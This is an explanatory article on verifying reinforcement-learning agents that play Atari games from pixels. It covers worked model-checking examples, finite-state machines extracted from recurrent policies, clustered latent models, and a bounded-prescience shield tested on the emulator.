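# Verified Finite Models of Reinforcement Learning Environments Seen as Pixels

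## What does it mean to verify a finite model of a game seen as pixels?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents use a neural network to choose actions based on images, such as video game frames or the view from a camera. Nobody can test such a network on every image it might receive, so an agent with a high average score may still occasionally do something dangerous.

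Formal verification tries to settle questions of this kind by proof or exhaustive calculation. One of its main techniques, model checking, takes a finite list of states and the possible moves between them, and computes whether a property holds, or with what probability. An environment that reaches the agent as images comes with no such list, so several research groups have built a finite model to stand in for the environment, or for the agent's decision rule, and checked that instead. Checking the finite model is usually easier than showing that the answer also holds for the original game or robot.

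### States, frames and policies

Much of this work uses the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that became the standard way for agents to play its games on an emulator. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the console has 128 bytes of working memory. Its joystick and button allow 18 inputs. The screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in 128 colours.

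The state of an environment is everything about the present that affects what happens next. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) describes the state of an Atari game as the contents of the memory plus a set of registers and timers. The console stores no separate copy of the picture. It computes each frame from the state by a fixed rule, and the agent receives that frame as its observation. A frame holds 235,200 bits, about 230 times as many as the working memory. But each state produces exactly one frame, so a game cannot show more distinct frames than it has states, and almost all possible images never appear.

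Different states can, however, produce the same frame. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Pong, a table tennis game in which one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The usual remedy is to give the network the last four frames at once, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. It comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which trained the first deep network to learn such games directly from the screen. Hausknecht and Stone could not find a game, among 49 in common use, where four frames left something important hidden. This is evidence but not proof that four frames are enough, so a verification result that treats them as the state relies on that assumption.

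A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. Usually there is also a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A single Pong frame does not meet this condition as a state, because predicting the ball's next position also requires the previous frame. Mnih and colleagues point out that treating the entire history of frames and actions as the state always restores the condition. The resulting MDP is finite, because every game ends, but it is enormous.

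A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Fixing the policy leaves no choice of action, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a probability for each successor. Training usually aims for a policy that maximizes total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 once for each step of delay.

Listing every state of an Atari game is infeasible because the working memory alone allows 2^1024 combinations, roughly 10^308. Brute-force lookahead is also infeasible. Bellemare and colleagues estimate that searching a single second ahead, with 18 possible inputs at each of 60 frames, would take about 10^75 simulation steps.

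### A game with four states

Suppose someone has reduced a game, played under a fixed policy, to four states. In "clear", nothing is near the agent. In "threat", something is about to hit it. "Goal" and "hit" end the game. From clear, the agent stays in clear with probability 0.8, meets a threat with probability 0.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1. From threat, it returns to clear or is hit, each with probability 0.5.

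Stating a property requires labels on the states. Here the state "hit" is labelled unsafe and the state "goal" is labelled goal. In a real game, the labels might come from the counter of remaining lives, the score, or pixels of a certain colour in a certain place. A reach-avoid property requires reaching a goal state without first entering an unsafe one.

Write p for the probability of ever being hit when starting from clear, and q for the same probability when starting from threat. Each must equal the average of the values one step later:

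p = 0.8p + 0.1q

q = 0.5p + 0.5

Substituting the expression for q into the equation for p gives 0.15p = 0.05, so p is 1/3 and q is 2/3. Every game eventually ends in goal or hit, so the reach-avoid property holds from clear with probability 2/3.

With thousands of states, model checkers mostly compute such numbers by value iteration. The algorithm starts with the value 1 for hit and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average over its successors. After one round, threat is at 0.5 and clear is still at 0. Clear rises to 0.05 after two rounds, 0.250 after ten and about 0.315 after twenty, approaching 1/3. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), a review, names value iteration as the method that probabilistic model checkers use most, because it is fast and scales well. In the worst case it needs exponentially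 many rounds, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), but on common benchmarks it often outperforms general-purpose linear programming solvers, which have a better theoretical guarantee.

A small change between rounds doesn't guarantee that a value is close to the true answer, so it is hard to know when to stop. Between the ninth and tenth rounds, the value of clear changes by only 0.014 but is still 0.083 from the true answer. Interval iteration adds a second sequence that approaches the answer from above, starting at 1 for every state except the goal. After ten rounds the two sequences enclose the answer between 0.250 and 0.477, and after fifty they are within 0.001 of each other. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) provides a version with machine-checked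 proofs of correctness.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways a model checker can produce a wrong number: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in third-party software it calls. The paper proposes that the checker also print a certificate, a set of values that a much simpler program can test. In the four-state game, the values 0.34 for clear and 0.67 for threat certify that the risk from clear is at most 0.34. One round of averaging changes them to 0.339 and 0.67. Because neither value rises, a theorem about such updates guarantees that the true probabilities are no higher than the original values.

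A checker can also compute the lowest and highest probability that any policy could achieve, without being given a policy. Suppose the agent has a second action in the threat state that returns it to clear with probability 0.8. An agent that always used it would be hit with probability 1/6, so the probability for the MDP ranges from 1/6 to 1/3. Some work on learned models instead uses a discounted probability, in which a hit after t steps counts for γ^t. With γ at 0.99 and the original action, the risk from clear is 0.308 instead of 0.333, only because later hits count for less.

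All of this assumes that the four sets of probabilities are correct. Suppose the true chance of a threat from clear is 0.12 and the true chance of reaching the goal is 0.08. The equation becomes 0.14p = 0.06, and the risk of being hit is 3/7, or about 0.43. An error of 0.02 in the probabilities for a single step has changed the risk by almost 0.1.

The error grows because the model repeats it at every step the agent spends in clear, which in the true game averages 7.14 steps before play ends. At each step, the model wrongly shifts 0.02 of probability from threat, where its computed risk is 2/3, to goal, where the risk is zero. The gap is therefore 7.14 × 0.02 × 2/3 = 0.095. In longer games the same small error can accumulate over more steps, and a general formula bounds the resulting error for learned models.

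### From frames to codes

The example specified its four states in advance. For a game on a screen, a learned map called the embedding function, usually written φ, assigns each original state or image to a latent state. The latent states and the estimated probabilities of moving between them form the latent model, a smaller MDP in which a computer can visit every state.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, represent a latent state as a short string of bits. Some bits hold labels copied directly from the environment, so the network can never give a safe state and an unsafe one the same code. The network produces only the remaining bits. With two label bits, for goal and unsafe, followed by one learned bit, the four-state game could have the codes 000 for clear, 001 for threat, 100 for goal and 010 for hit.

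The guarantees in this approach cover a new, latent policy, which chooses actions from the code alone. The original network takes the full input, so it may act differently on two inputs with the same code. Delgrange and colleagues therefore train the latent policy to imitate the original one, then measure how well the latent policy plays in the real environment.

They measure the model's error with the transition loss, L_P. For a state that occurs in real play, encoding the environment's next state gives a distribution over latent states. L_P is the average distance between this distribution and the one the latent model predicts. The distance is the least amount of probability one has to move, weighted by how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For the mistaken model of the four-state game, if every pair of states counts as one unit apart, the distance is 0.02 at clear and zero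 at threat, so the average is a little below 0.02.

### When merging images loses nothing

An embedding function discards information by design, and bisimulation is the standard way to define which information it can discard safely. A bisimulation relates two states only if they have the same labels, the same rewards and, for every action, the same probability of moving to each class of related states. Two frames that differ only in the colour of the sky may be bisimilar, but if the state includes the ball's direction, two frames with the ball in the same place and flying in opposite directions would normally not be.

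For the latent model, this means that the probability of moving from φ(s) to a latent state z under action a must equal the total probability, in the original environment, of moving from s under a to any state that φ maps to z. Labels and rewards must also match. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) prove in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that safety properties, value functions and bisimulation relations all transfer between the two systems when an encoder meets conditions of this kind. They call the requirement deliberately strong and say that many abstractions in use do not meet it.

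Suppose the four-state game comes in a day version and a night version, equally common, and the light never changes during play. By day, the chance of moving from clear to a threat is 0.08 and the chance of moving from clear to the goal is 0.12; by night, these chances are swapped. The risk of being hit is then 1/4 by day and 3/7 by night. An embedding function that ignores the sky merges the two versions, and a model fitted to all the recorded play gives a risk of about 0.34. That figure is correct as an average over many games, but it is wrong for any particular game, and at night it understates the risk.

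Exact bisimulation almost never holds for a learned model, if only because its probabilities are estimates. At best, it holds approximately, with a known margin of error. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that formal reasoning on a model distilled from a neural network gives guarantees only if the distillation comes with bounds on its error.

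### Three ways to count states

Papers in this field report model size in different ways, and the numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same model. The nominal count is the number of codes that could occur, the visited count is the number that occurred in recorded play, and the minimal count is the number of states left after merging equivalent ones.

In the four-state game, four-bit codes give a nominal count of 16. Recorded play might contain only five of those codes, with two for the clear state because the network assigned one to dark backgrounds and another to light ones, though the dangers are identical. The visited count would then be five. The two codes for the clear state are bisimilar, so the minimal count would be four.

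In a real case, the gap between possible and observed codes can be far larger. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, encoded the memory of a Pong-playing network in 64 units with three possible values each. That allows 3^64 codes, about 3 × 10^30, but only 380 occurred in recorded play, and merging reduced these to four. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, by Delgrange and colleagues, lists 512 to 16,384 states for five control tasks, none of them based on images. Those figures count every possible code of 9 to 14 bits, whether or not it occurs.

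Neither the nominal nor the visited count is a fully reliable measure of the model's size. The nominal set may contain codes that no image ever produces, and a checker that includes them can report behaviour that cannot occur in the game. Zhang and colleagues rule this out in one of their theorems by requiring every latent state to correspond to at least one original state. The visited set may omit rare but dangerous situations, because it depends on how long somebody recorded and which policy was playing.

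### What the check covers and how far it reaches

A model checker can work on three quite different objects, and each supports different conclusions.

One kind of finite model describes the policy's own memory. Some networks carry an internal memory from step to step, and researchers have turned this into a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed output, here an action. The machine reads a coded observation, moves to its next state and outputs that state's action. An analyst can use it to find out whether the policy relies on its memory at all, or whether it can ever get stuck repeating one action. But the machine doesn't model how the game responds, so an analyst can't use it to work out how likely the agent is to be hit.

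A learned model of the environment under a policy contains the game's responses, so we can use it to answer that question. The answer depends on the estimated probabilities and applies to the policy that produced them. If the agent later plays differently, it may spend its time in states where nobody has measured the model's error.

The remaining object to verify is the game itself. Because the emulator can save and restore its state, a program can run the game and agent together and inspect what happens, as Giacobbe and Kroening's group did. The same method can serve as a shield, a component that overrides actions it classifies as unsafe while the agent runs. It checks the game directly, without a learned model, but it needs an emulator or another system whose state can be saved and restored, which a robot on a street does not have.

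Results also differ in strength. An exact result follows from a calculation that covers every case in its stated scope, though that scope may include only certain starting positions or a limited number of steps. Other results hold with a stated confidence. They rest on a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, an error limit that researchers estimate from samples and that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Estimating the chance of a threat in the four-state game to within 0.02 at 95 percent confidence takes about 4,600 independent observations of what follows the clear state, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical tool. Even then, the risk of being hit could be off by about 0.1.

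The weakest kind of result is agreement observed in tests. Koul and colleagues compared their finite machines with the original networks by game score, and in Pong both reached 21 points. Equal scores make it likely that the machine captures what the network normally does, but they put no limit on how differently the two might act in situations that didn't come up in the test games.

What is verified and how strongly it is verified can vary independently, and this is where claims of verification most often need closer scrutiny. For example, a model checker may compute the risk in a latent model to many decimal places, while only a handful of test runs connect that model to the game. The computed risk is then exact for the model, but only those test runs support applying it to the game.

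## How small are the finite machines extracted from Atari-playing networks?

The smallest finite models of Atari play describe the agent rather than the game. Koul and colleagues extracted Moore machines from networks trained on six games, and five of the minimal machines had 14 states or fewer. The machines are small partly because some of the networks had learned very simple policies, and partly because the researchers recorded play in games without randomness, then merged states that could not be told apart using the recording.

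### From a recurrent network to a table of states

The networks are recurrent, so they carry a memory from one step to the next. Each receives one frame at a time, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels and converted to greyscale, so information about movement has to come from the memory. Four convolutional layers, a standard design for images, turn the frame into a list of features. A recurrent layer combines these features with the old memory, a list of 32 numbers, to produce the new memory. A final layer computes the action probabilities from the memory alone. This is the layout of a Moore machine, with the memory as the state, but the features and the memory consist of real numbers, so the states can't be written as a finite list.

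To get one, Koul and colleagues used quantized bottleneck networks. Each is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Here the middle layer also rounds, so that every unit in it takes the value −1, 0 or +1. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, the output for an input x is

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))).

Two details make such a network trainable. Before rounding, each unit applies 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around zero. The usual tanh is steep there, which makes it hard for a unit to settle on 0. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm skips it when computing weight updates.

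The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a recurrent network to play the game by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Let it play, and save the features and the memory at every step. For variety, the network plays normally for a random number of steps and then takes random actions 30 percent of the time.
3. Train one autoencoder on the saved features, with 100 or 400 units in its middle layer, and another on the saved memories, with 64 or 128.
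4. Insert both into the network, on the connections that carry the features and the memory. If they reproduced their inputs perfectly, the network would play exactly as before.
5. Since they don't, fine-tune the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
6. Let the combined network play, and record the old memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action at each step. Every memory code that occurs becomes a state and every feature code becomes an input symbol. A table then gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol that occurred.
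7. Minimize the table by merging equivalent states, and also merge symbols that always have the same effect.

Fine-tuning matters a lot in some games. In Breakout, it raised the combined networks' scores from between 25 and 85 to between 377 and 423. Koul and colleagues also tried to train quantized networks from scratch, without a recurrent network to copy, but none played Atari well.

They first tested the method on small artificial problems with known answers. In one, the agent has to remember which of four modes is active and count how long it has lasted, and the correct machine has ten states. Three of four bottleneck settings recovered exactly that machine. The fourth produced the right actions 98 percent of the time, but its minimal machine had 50 states. Similarly, when a network had to recognize strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, one setting gave the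 correct four states, while another, at 96 percent accuracy, gave 115. So a slightly wrong machine can be much larger than the right one. Nobody knows the right machine for Atari, so the state counts there can't be checked in the same way.

### Results for six games

The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | States in recorded play | States after minimization | Input symbols after minimization | Original network's score | Minimal machine's score |
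| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

The three-state Pong machine has one state per action. The input symbol alone determines the next state, so the machine needs no memory. This is surprising because a single Pong frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. A likely explanation is that the game had no randomness, so the network only had to recognize points in a course of play that hardly varied.

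The machines for Freeway and Bowling are more extreme, with only one input symbol each. Every frame gets the same code, so the image cannot affect the next action. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the machine always moves up. In Bowling, the machine goes through an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop.

Both machines matched the original scores without any fine-tuning, so whatever information the autoencoder erased made no difference to the score. This is possible because, in a game without randomness, the same actions always lead to the same result, so a fixed sequence that scores well once will score well every time. That sequence may not be the best way to play. Koul and colleagues list a Freeway score of 30.3 for an earlier agent and 21 for their own.

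The Breakout machines kept only about half of the original score. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to a rare moment after the first wall of bricks is cleared, when the player has to press the fire button to continue. The fine-tuned network never presses it, and the game times out. An autoencoder learns to keep its average error low over the recorded frames, and so few frames come from this moment that getting them wrong barely raises the average. According to *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), one wall is worth 448 points. All four machines scored less than that, so they must also have lost some points before clearing the wall, at least in some games.

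For verification, this failure is more worrying than the lost points. Dangerous situations are also often rare, so an autoencoder trained this way may blur the frames a safety check depends on.

Koul and colleagues did not model how any of the games respond to the agent. They also did not check any temporal properties, which are statements about the order of events, such as reach-avoid properties. They suggest analyzing formal properties as future work. That analysis would have to deal with gaps in the tables, because a cell has an entry only if its combination of state and input symbol came up in play. The table for a Pong machine with 380 states and 374 input symbols has 142,120 cells.

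### Why minimization goes so far

The gaps also help explain why the minimal machines are so small. Koul and colleagues used an algorithm that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for machines with incomplete tables. It treats a blank as compatible with any entry, so it can merge two states unless a filled entry rules it out.

Suppose states A and B both output "left", and the recording contains A only with symbol 1 and B only with symbol 2. If their successors are compatible too, the algorithm may merge A and B into one state that responds to both symbols. The merged machine reproduces the recording perfectly. But nobody has observed how the network responds to symbol 2 in state A, and the merged machine uses B's response there.

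Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied the unminimized machines because the minimal ones were so hard to interpret. In one minimal Ms. Pac-Man machine, a single state handled a frame from early in the game, a frame with a ghost right next to the player, and a frame from near the end with few rewards left. Minimization keeps the machine's outputs the same on the recorded data, but it merges situations regardless of whether they are related.

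Their alternative is to find decision points, the states whose successor depends on the image. They collapse long sequences without a branch into a single arrow, unroll loops that the machine passes through only once, and combine parallel arrows. None of this changes how the machine behaves. They then prune the machine by deleting one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sending the machine down the most common branch instead. They keep each change if the score doesn't fall.

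The table below gives the results for seven Atari games and for Lunar Lander, a landing task that involves randomness and gives the agent a list of measurements rather than an image. The figures are for the larger of two bottleneck settings.

| Task | States in recorded play | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States after minimization instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
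| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 |

Boxing is the clearest case. Before minimization, none of its machine's 1,097 states has more than one possible successor, so the machine is in effect a transcript of one game. Minimization merges these into 14 states, and the merging makes every one of them a decision point.

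In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen. After the simplifications, the Pong machine had one decision point, which it reached once per rally, and the images that led to different branches looked almost identical. Danesh and colleagues found that the ball starts from a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds. The network had learned a separate routine for each, though either routine would have worked for both.

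Most of the machines branched on the screen before pruning, so this result doesn't mean that the original networks ignored it. They just didn't need it to get their score in a game that always unfolds in the same way. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with stronger agents trained with R2D2, a newer algorithm. The machines were larger, with up to 3,391 states for Breakout, but pruning again left no decision points in any game.

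The number of states also depends heavily on the network. Koul and colleagues found 26 to 49 states and one input symbol for Bowling. With a slightly different network and different bottleneck sizes, Danesh and colleagues found 608 to 630 states and more than 500 symbols, for the same score of 60. Neither number is a good measure of how complicated Bowling is.

Results differ when the environment is random. In Lunar Lander, most of the decision points remained after pruning. Minimization reduced the machine to 19 states, but the average score fell from 204.9 to 147. A machine equivalent to the original in every situation should have scored the same, apart from chance variation. The drop suggests that new games reached combinations missing from the recording, and that the merged machine responded badly to them.

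When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, the machines from different games shared some states, but most were separate. They suggest that the quantization may be inadequate, or that the networks may really store many separate routines and follow whichever is closest to the current situation. In either case, the number of visited states would probably keep growing as researchers recorded more games.

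Model checking either version of such a machine would therefore reveal little. Any property established in the full Boxing machine would be a property of one recorded game, and replaying that game would check it just as well. In the minimal machine, the model checker would also explore paths that combine unrelated parts of the recording and that the network may never follow.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also objects that the agent acts as if it were following the extracted machine but works differently internally. This matters only if the original network stays in use. If the machine itself plays the game, situations missing from the recording are still a problem.

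### Clustering the game and the player together

In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues built small models from deep Q-networks that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. These models also capture how the game responds. Deep Q-networks have no memory and estimate the future reward of each action from the last few frames.

For each game, the researchers recorded 120,000 game states and the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer for each one. They reduced these numbers to two coordinates with t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data, and added the network's estimate of future reward as a third. They grouped the resulting points into clusters with a version of the k-means algorithm that also considers the points just before and after each one in the game. Each cluster became a state of the model. Each transition covers the play from entering one cluster to entering another, and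 they estimated its probability by counting how often it happened.

The models had between 15 and 25 states. Zahavy and colleagues limited the search to this range because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple, so the size mainly reflects what a person can read. The models were still informative. In Breakout, several clusters corresponded to digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and others to keeping the ball above the bricks afterwards. One cluster contained the effects of an emulator bug that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel.

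Zahavy and colleagues evaluated the models by comparing their predicted rewards with the network's own estimates, and the two were close. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better on the selection criteria. The researchers also used the models to detect when a game was going badly, so that a person could take over. The average reward in the games that the detector did not flag was higher than in all test games, by 36 percent for Breakout, 20 percent for Seaquest and 4.7 percent for Pac-Man. These gains come from excluding the flagged games, which no person took over and finished.

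Nobody checked a safety property on these models, and the way they were built would make the result of such a check hard to trust. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not necessarily Markovian, because where the agent goes next may depend on how it entered a cluster as well as which cluster it is in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016), which clusters the same kind of data, notes that standard clustering algorithms assume independent samples, but successive moments of a game depend on each other.

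Omitting rare events is a more serious problem for safety. To keep the models simple, Zahavy and colleagues cut transitions with a probability below 0.1. If an agent had a 5 percent chance of being hit each time it left a certain cluster, the model would leave out that danger, and a model checker could report a risk of zero.

### Model checking a controller in a known environment

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) uses quantized bottlenecks for verification. Its environments are partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which an observation may not reveal the whole state. The observations come from a short finite list rather than from images, and the researchers have a complete model of the environment from the start. They need this model because, in their view, an extracted controller alone is not enough to prove anything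 meaningful.

Since the observations are already discrete, only the memory needs an autoencoder. Carr and colleagues let the quantized network play and turn the memory codes that occur into the nodes of a finite controller. They then combine the controller with the environment to get an ordinary Markov chain, in which each state pairs an environment state with a memory node. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that the chain satisfies the property, or the chain's expected cost.

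If the result isn't good enough, the calculation identifies the pairs responsible. The researchers then look at how random the controller's choices are for those pairs. Nearly random choices suggest that the network has had too little training on these situations, so they train it further on them. If the choices are firm but wrong, they give the controller more memory nodes.

The environments had between 9 and 160,000 states, and the controllers had between 2 and 16 memory nodes. The largest environment had a reach-avoid property, meaning the agent had to reach a target without touching fixed or moving obstacles. A controller with nine nodes satisfied this property with probability 0.98, and the total run time was 8,173 seconds. The chain combining the environment and controller could have had up to 1.44 million states.

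The probability is exact for the controller in the modelled environment, up to the checker's numerical precision. It also covers situations that never came up while the network was playing, because the environment model includes every possible next state. It doesn't apply to the original recurrent network, which may act differently from the controller.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach to environments with up to 520,000 states. They argue that rounding each memory unit separately makes the number of nodes explode. Their network instead chooses directly among a number of nodes set by the user in advance. With three nodes, it usually did as well as a more traditional method that produced 4 to 20 nodes.

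In the largest environment, a drone problem, the recurrent network reached its target in about 61 percent of simulated runs. For the extracted controllers, the model checker Storm found a probability of 0.58, which is slightly lower but is calculated rather than estimated from simulation. An established planning tool achieved only 0.40 within its 30-minute limit.

Hudák and colleagues also trained controllers for families of environments, with up to 12,000 variants, and computed the result for the worst variant. Extraction was harder for these families. In some, the controllers did clearly worse than the networks they came from, and a further test showed that the limit on memory caused the drop.

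### Recent automata from camera images

All of this depends on a complete list of the environment's states, so none of it carries over directly to Atari. Researchers who start from images have mostly extracted machines for other purposes. *Program Machine Policy* (2023), for example, describes agents that switch between short readable programs, and uses the method of Koul and colleagues to make the switching rule readable too. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reduces Atari frames to 16 features, derives an interpretable policy from them, and evaluates the policy by asking people how understandable and trustworthy they find it.

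*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extracts a Mealy machine from robots that work with camera images. Unlike in a Moore machine, the output depends on the current input as well as the state. The method clusters the images and joint positions from demonstrations and uses the clusters as input symbols. A recurrent network then summarizes the history at each moment, and histories with similar enough summaries become one state.

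Pan and colleagues adapt L* to decide which states and transitions the automaton needs. L* is a classic algorithm that learns an automaton from queries about what would happen after any given sequence of inputs. Recorded demonstrations can't cover every sequence, so their version looks up what followed in similar recorded situations and leaves out combinations that never occurred. It then tests the automaton on further demonstrations and adds states if no path through it matches the recorded actions closely enough.

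In a test with real robots, the resulting policy stacked Lego bricks in 88 percent of attempts, compared with 59 percent for a much larger general-purpose robot model. Pan and colleagues mention support for formal verification as an advantage of finite-state machines, but they evaluate their own by its success rate and by structural measures, such as how distinct its clusters are, rather than by checking a temporal property.

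Such a check would also be limited in a way that doesn't apply to the Atari machines, because the automaton only proposes a rough action, the average of the demonstrated actions at that point. A neural network then adds a correction based on the current image, and the training objective doesn't penalize large corrections. Proving a property for every path through the automaton therefore wouldn't establish what the robot's arm does.

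## What does checking the Atari emulator directly show?

Instead of building a finite model, researchers can check an agent in the game itself, on the emulator. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Wijk did this in 2021 for agents playing 31 games. The agents violated most of the safety properties, and these violations are solid results. The satisfied properties are weaker evidence, because the checks covered only about 30 starting points, all within half a second of each other, in games without randomness.

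### Thirty games per property

The researchers judged Atari games too hard to abstract. Symbolic verification methods need the environment's rules written out, but in Atari these rules are contained in a program that runs inside the emulator, and even working out what the bytes in memory meant was difficult. So the researchers used explicit-state exploration, which visits states one by one by running the game.

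A safety property here requires that the game never enter an unsafe state. Because the memory was hard to read, the labels instead rely on the actions so far, the video frames, the life counter and the rewards.

Many properties can be checked using only the life counter. A state is unsafe if the emulator reports fewer lives than one step earlier. Other properties are checked using the rewards. In Boxing, the opponent wins by knockout after landing 100 punches, and the agent loses points only when punched, so the labelling program adds up the negative rewards and marks the state unsafe when they total −100.

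Some events don't show up clearly in either number. In Assault, the player loses a life by overheating, just as in any other death, although overheating is easier to avoid. To tell the two apart, the labelling program checks for pixels of certain colours in certain places, or tracks objects across the screen. The researchers say these labels took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. A wrong label would make the result wrong even if the exploration were perfect.

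The exploration is simple because nothing is random after the start. Each game state and action lead to exactly one next state, and the trained agents always choose the same action in the same situation. Game and agent together therefore form a Markov chain in which every transition probability is 0 or 1. Each starting state has only one possible trace (the full sequence of states in one game), and following it to the end visits every state the agent can reach from that start.

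To get more than one trace, the researchers let the game run without input for a while before the agent takes over. If s₀ is the initial state and P is the emulator's step function, the starting states are given by

sᵢ₊₁ = P(sᵢ, no-op),

where "no-op" means that the player does nothing. The full paper uses 30 of these states. Giacobbe and Kroening's poster gives the number of idle frames as anything from 0 to 30, which would make 31. An agent satisfies a property if none of its traces contains an unsafe state.

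### What the agents got wrong

The full paper covers 43 properties and seven agents, for a total of 301 analyses. The agent satisfied the property in 72 of them (24 percent). All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and all seven satisfied four. Those four account for 28 of the 72 passes, and the other 44 are spread over the remaining 15 properties.

The size of the suite differs between versions. The full paper gives 30 games in one place and 31 in another. The published three-page version and the poster both give 42 properties for 31 games, and the bars in the published chart add up to 42. So 42 properties and 31 games are the better figures for the final suite, while the total of 301 analyses belongs to the full paper. The full paper has seven agents, and the published version has six. The code repository, *bounded-prescience* by Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, mentions nine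 agents and lists some properties more than once, so it doesn't explain the differences.

The published version sorts the properties by difficulty. An agent that acts at random satisfies the "minimal" ones more than half the time. The "shallow" ones, such as not stepping out of bounds in a basketball game, require no planning. The table shows how the six agents did with and without the shield that the researchers later built.

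| Type of property | Number | All agents violate it | All agents satisfy it | All violate it, with shield | All satisfy it, with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shallow | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Difficult | 34 | 23 | 0 | 22 | 1 |

The full paper defines "minimal" differently, as whatever an agent needs to reach a tenth of a human's score. By that definition, only three of the four properties that every agent satisfied are minimal.

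The failures on difficult properties are less alarming than they look, because a good human player would violate many of these properties too. At least 20 of them simply require that the agent never lose a life, and many Atari games end only when the player has lost the last one. Others are closer to performance targets than to safety requirements. Under one Bowling property, leaving any pin standing is unsafe, and one Boxing property requires the agent to knock out its opponent.

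The agents' failures on the shallow properties are harder to excuse. None of the four shallow properties held for all six agents, although some agents satisfied a property as demanding as not dying. Training an agent to score highly evidently doesn't teach it every simple precaution. Agents with more reward tended to have more safe traces (a correlation of 0.69), but no algorithm satisfied even half of the properties. Two agents trained with the same algorithm in different software also differed noticeably.

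In most analyses, either all 30 traces were safe or none were. The researchers take this to suggest that their properties are robust to random variation. It may also mean that the 30 starts produced very little variation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that idle starts have no effect in Freeway, so the 30 traces there may all be the same game.

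The full paper's conclusion suggests that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time and that violations are relatively rare. This seems to conflict with the paper's own figures, in which agents violated the property in 229 of 301 analyses, usually in every trace.

### A shield that looks five steps ahead

The researchers then used the same exploration to prevent violations. Their bounded-prescience shield runs alongside the agent, and the agent needs no further training. At each step, it does the following:

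1. Save the state of the emulator and let the agent play H steps ahead.
2. If nothing unsafe happens, restore the saved state and let the agent's action through.
3. Otherwise, go back and try other sequences, looking for an action that begins at least one safe sequence of H steps. If there are several, choose the one the agent ranks highest.
4. If there is no such action, let the agent do what it originally wanted.

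In Freeway, for example, the shield blocks "up" when a car is about to pass directly in front of the player, and otherwise doesn't intervene. Agents are safe most of the time at this range, so the search usually ends at the second step. The shield also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next, which further reduces computation.

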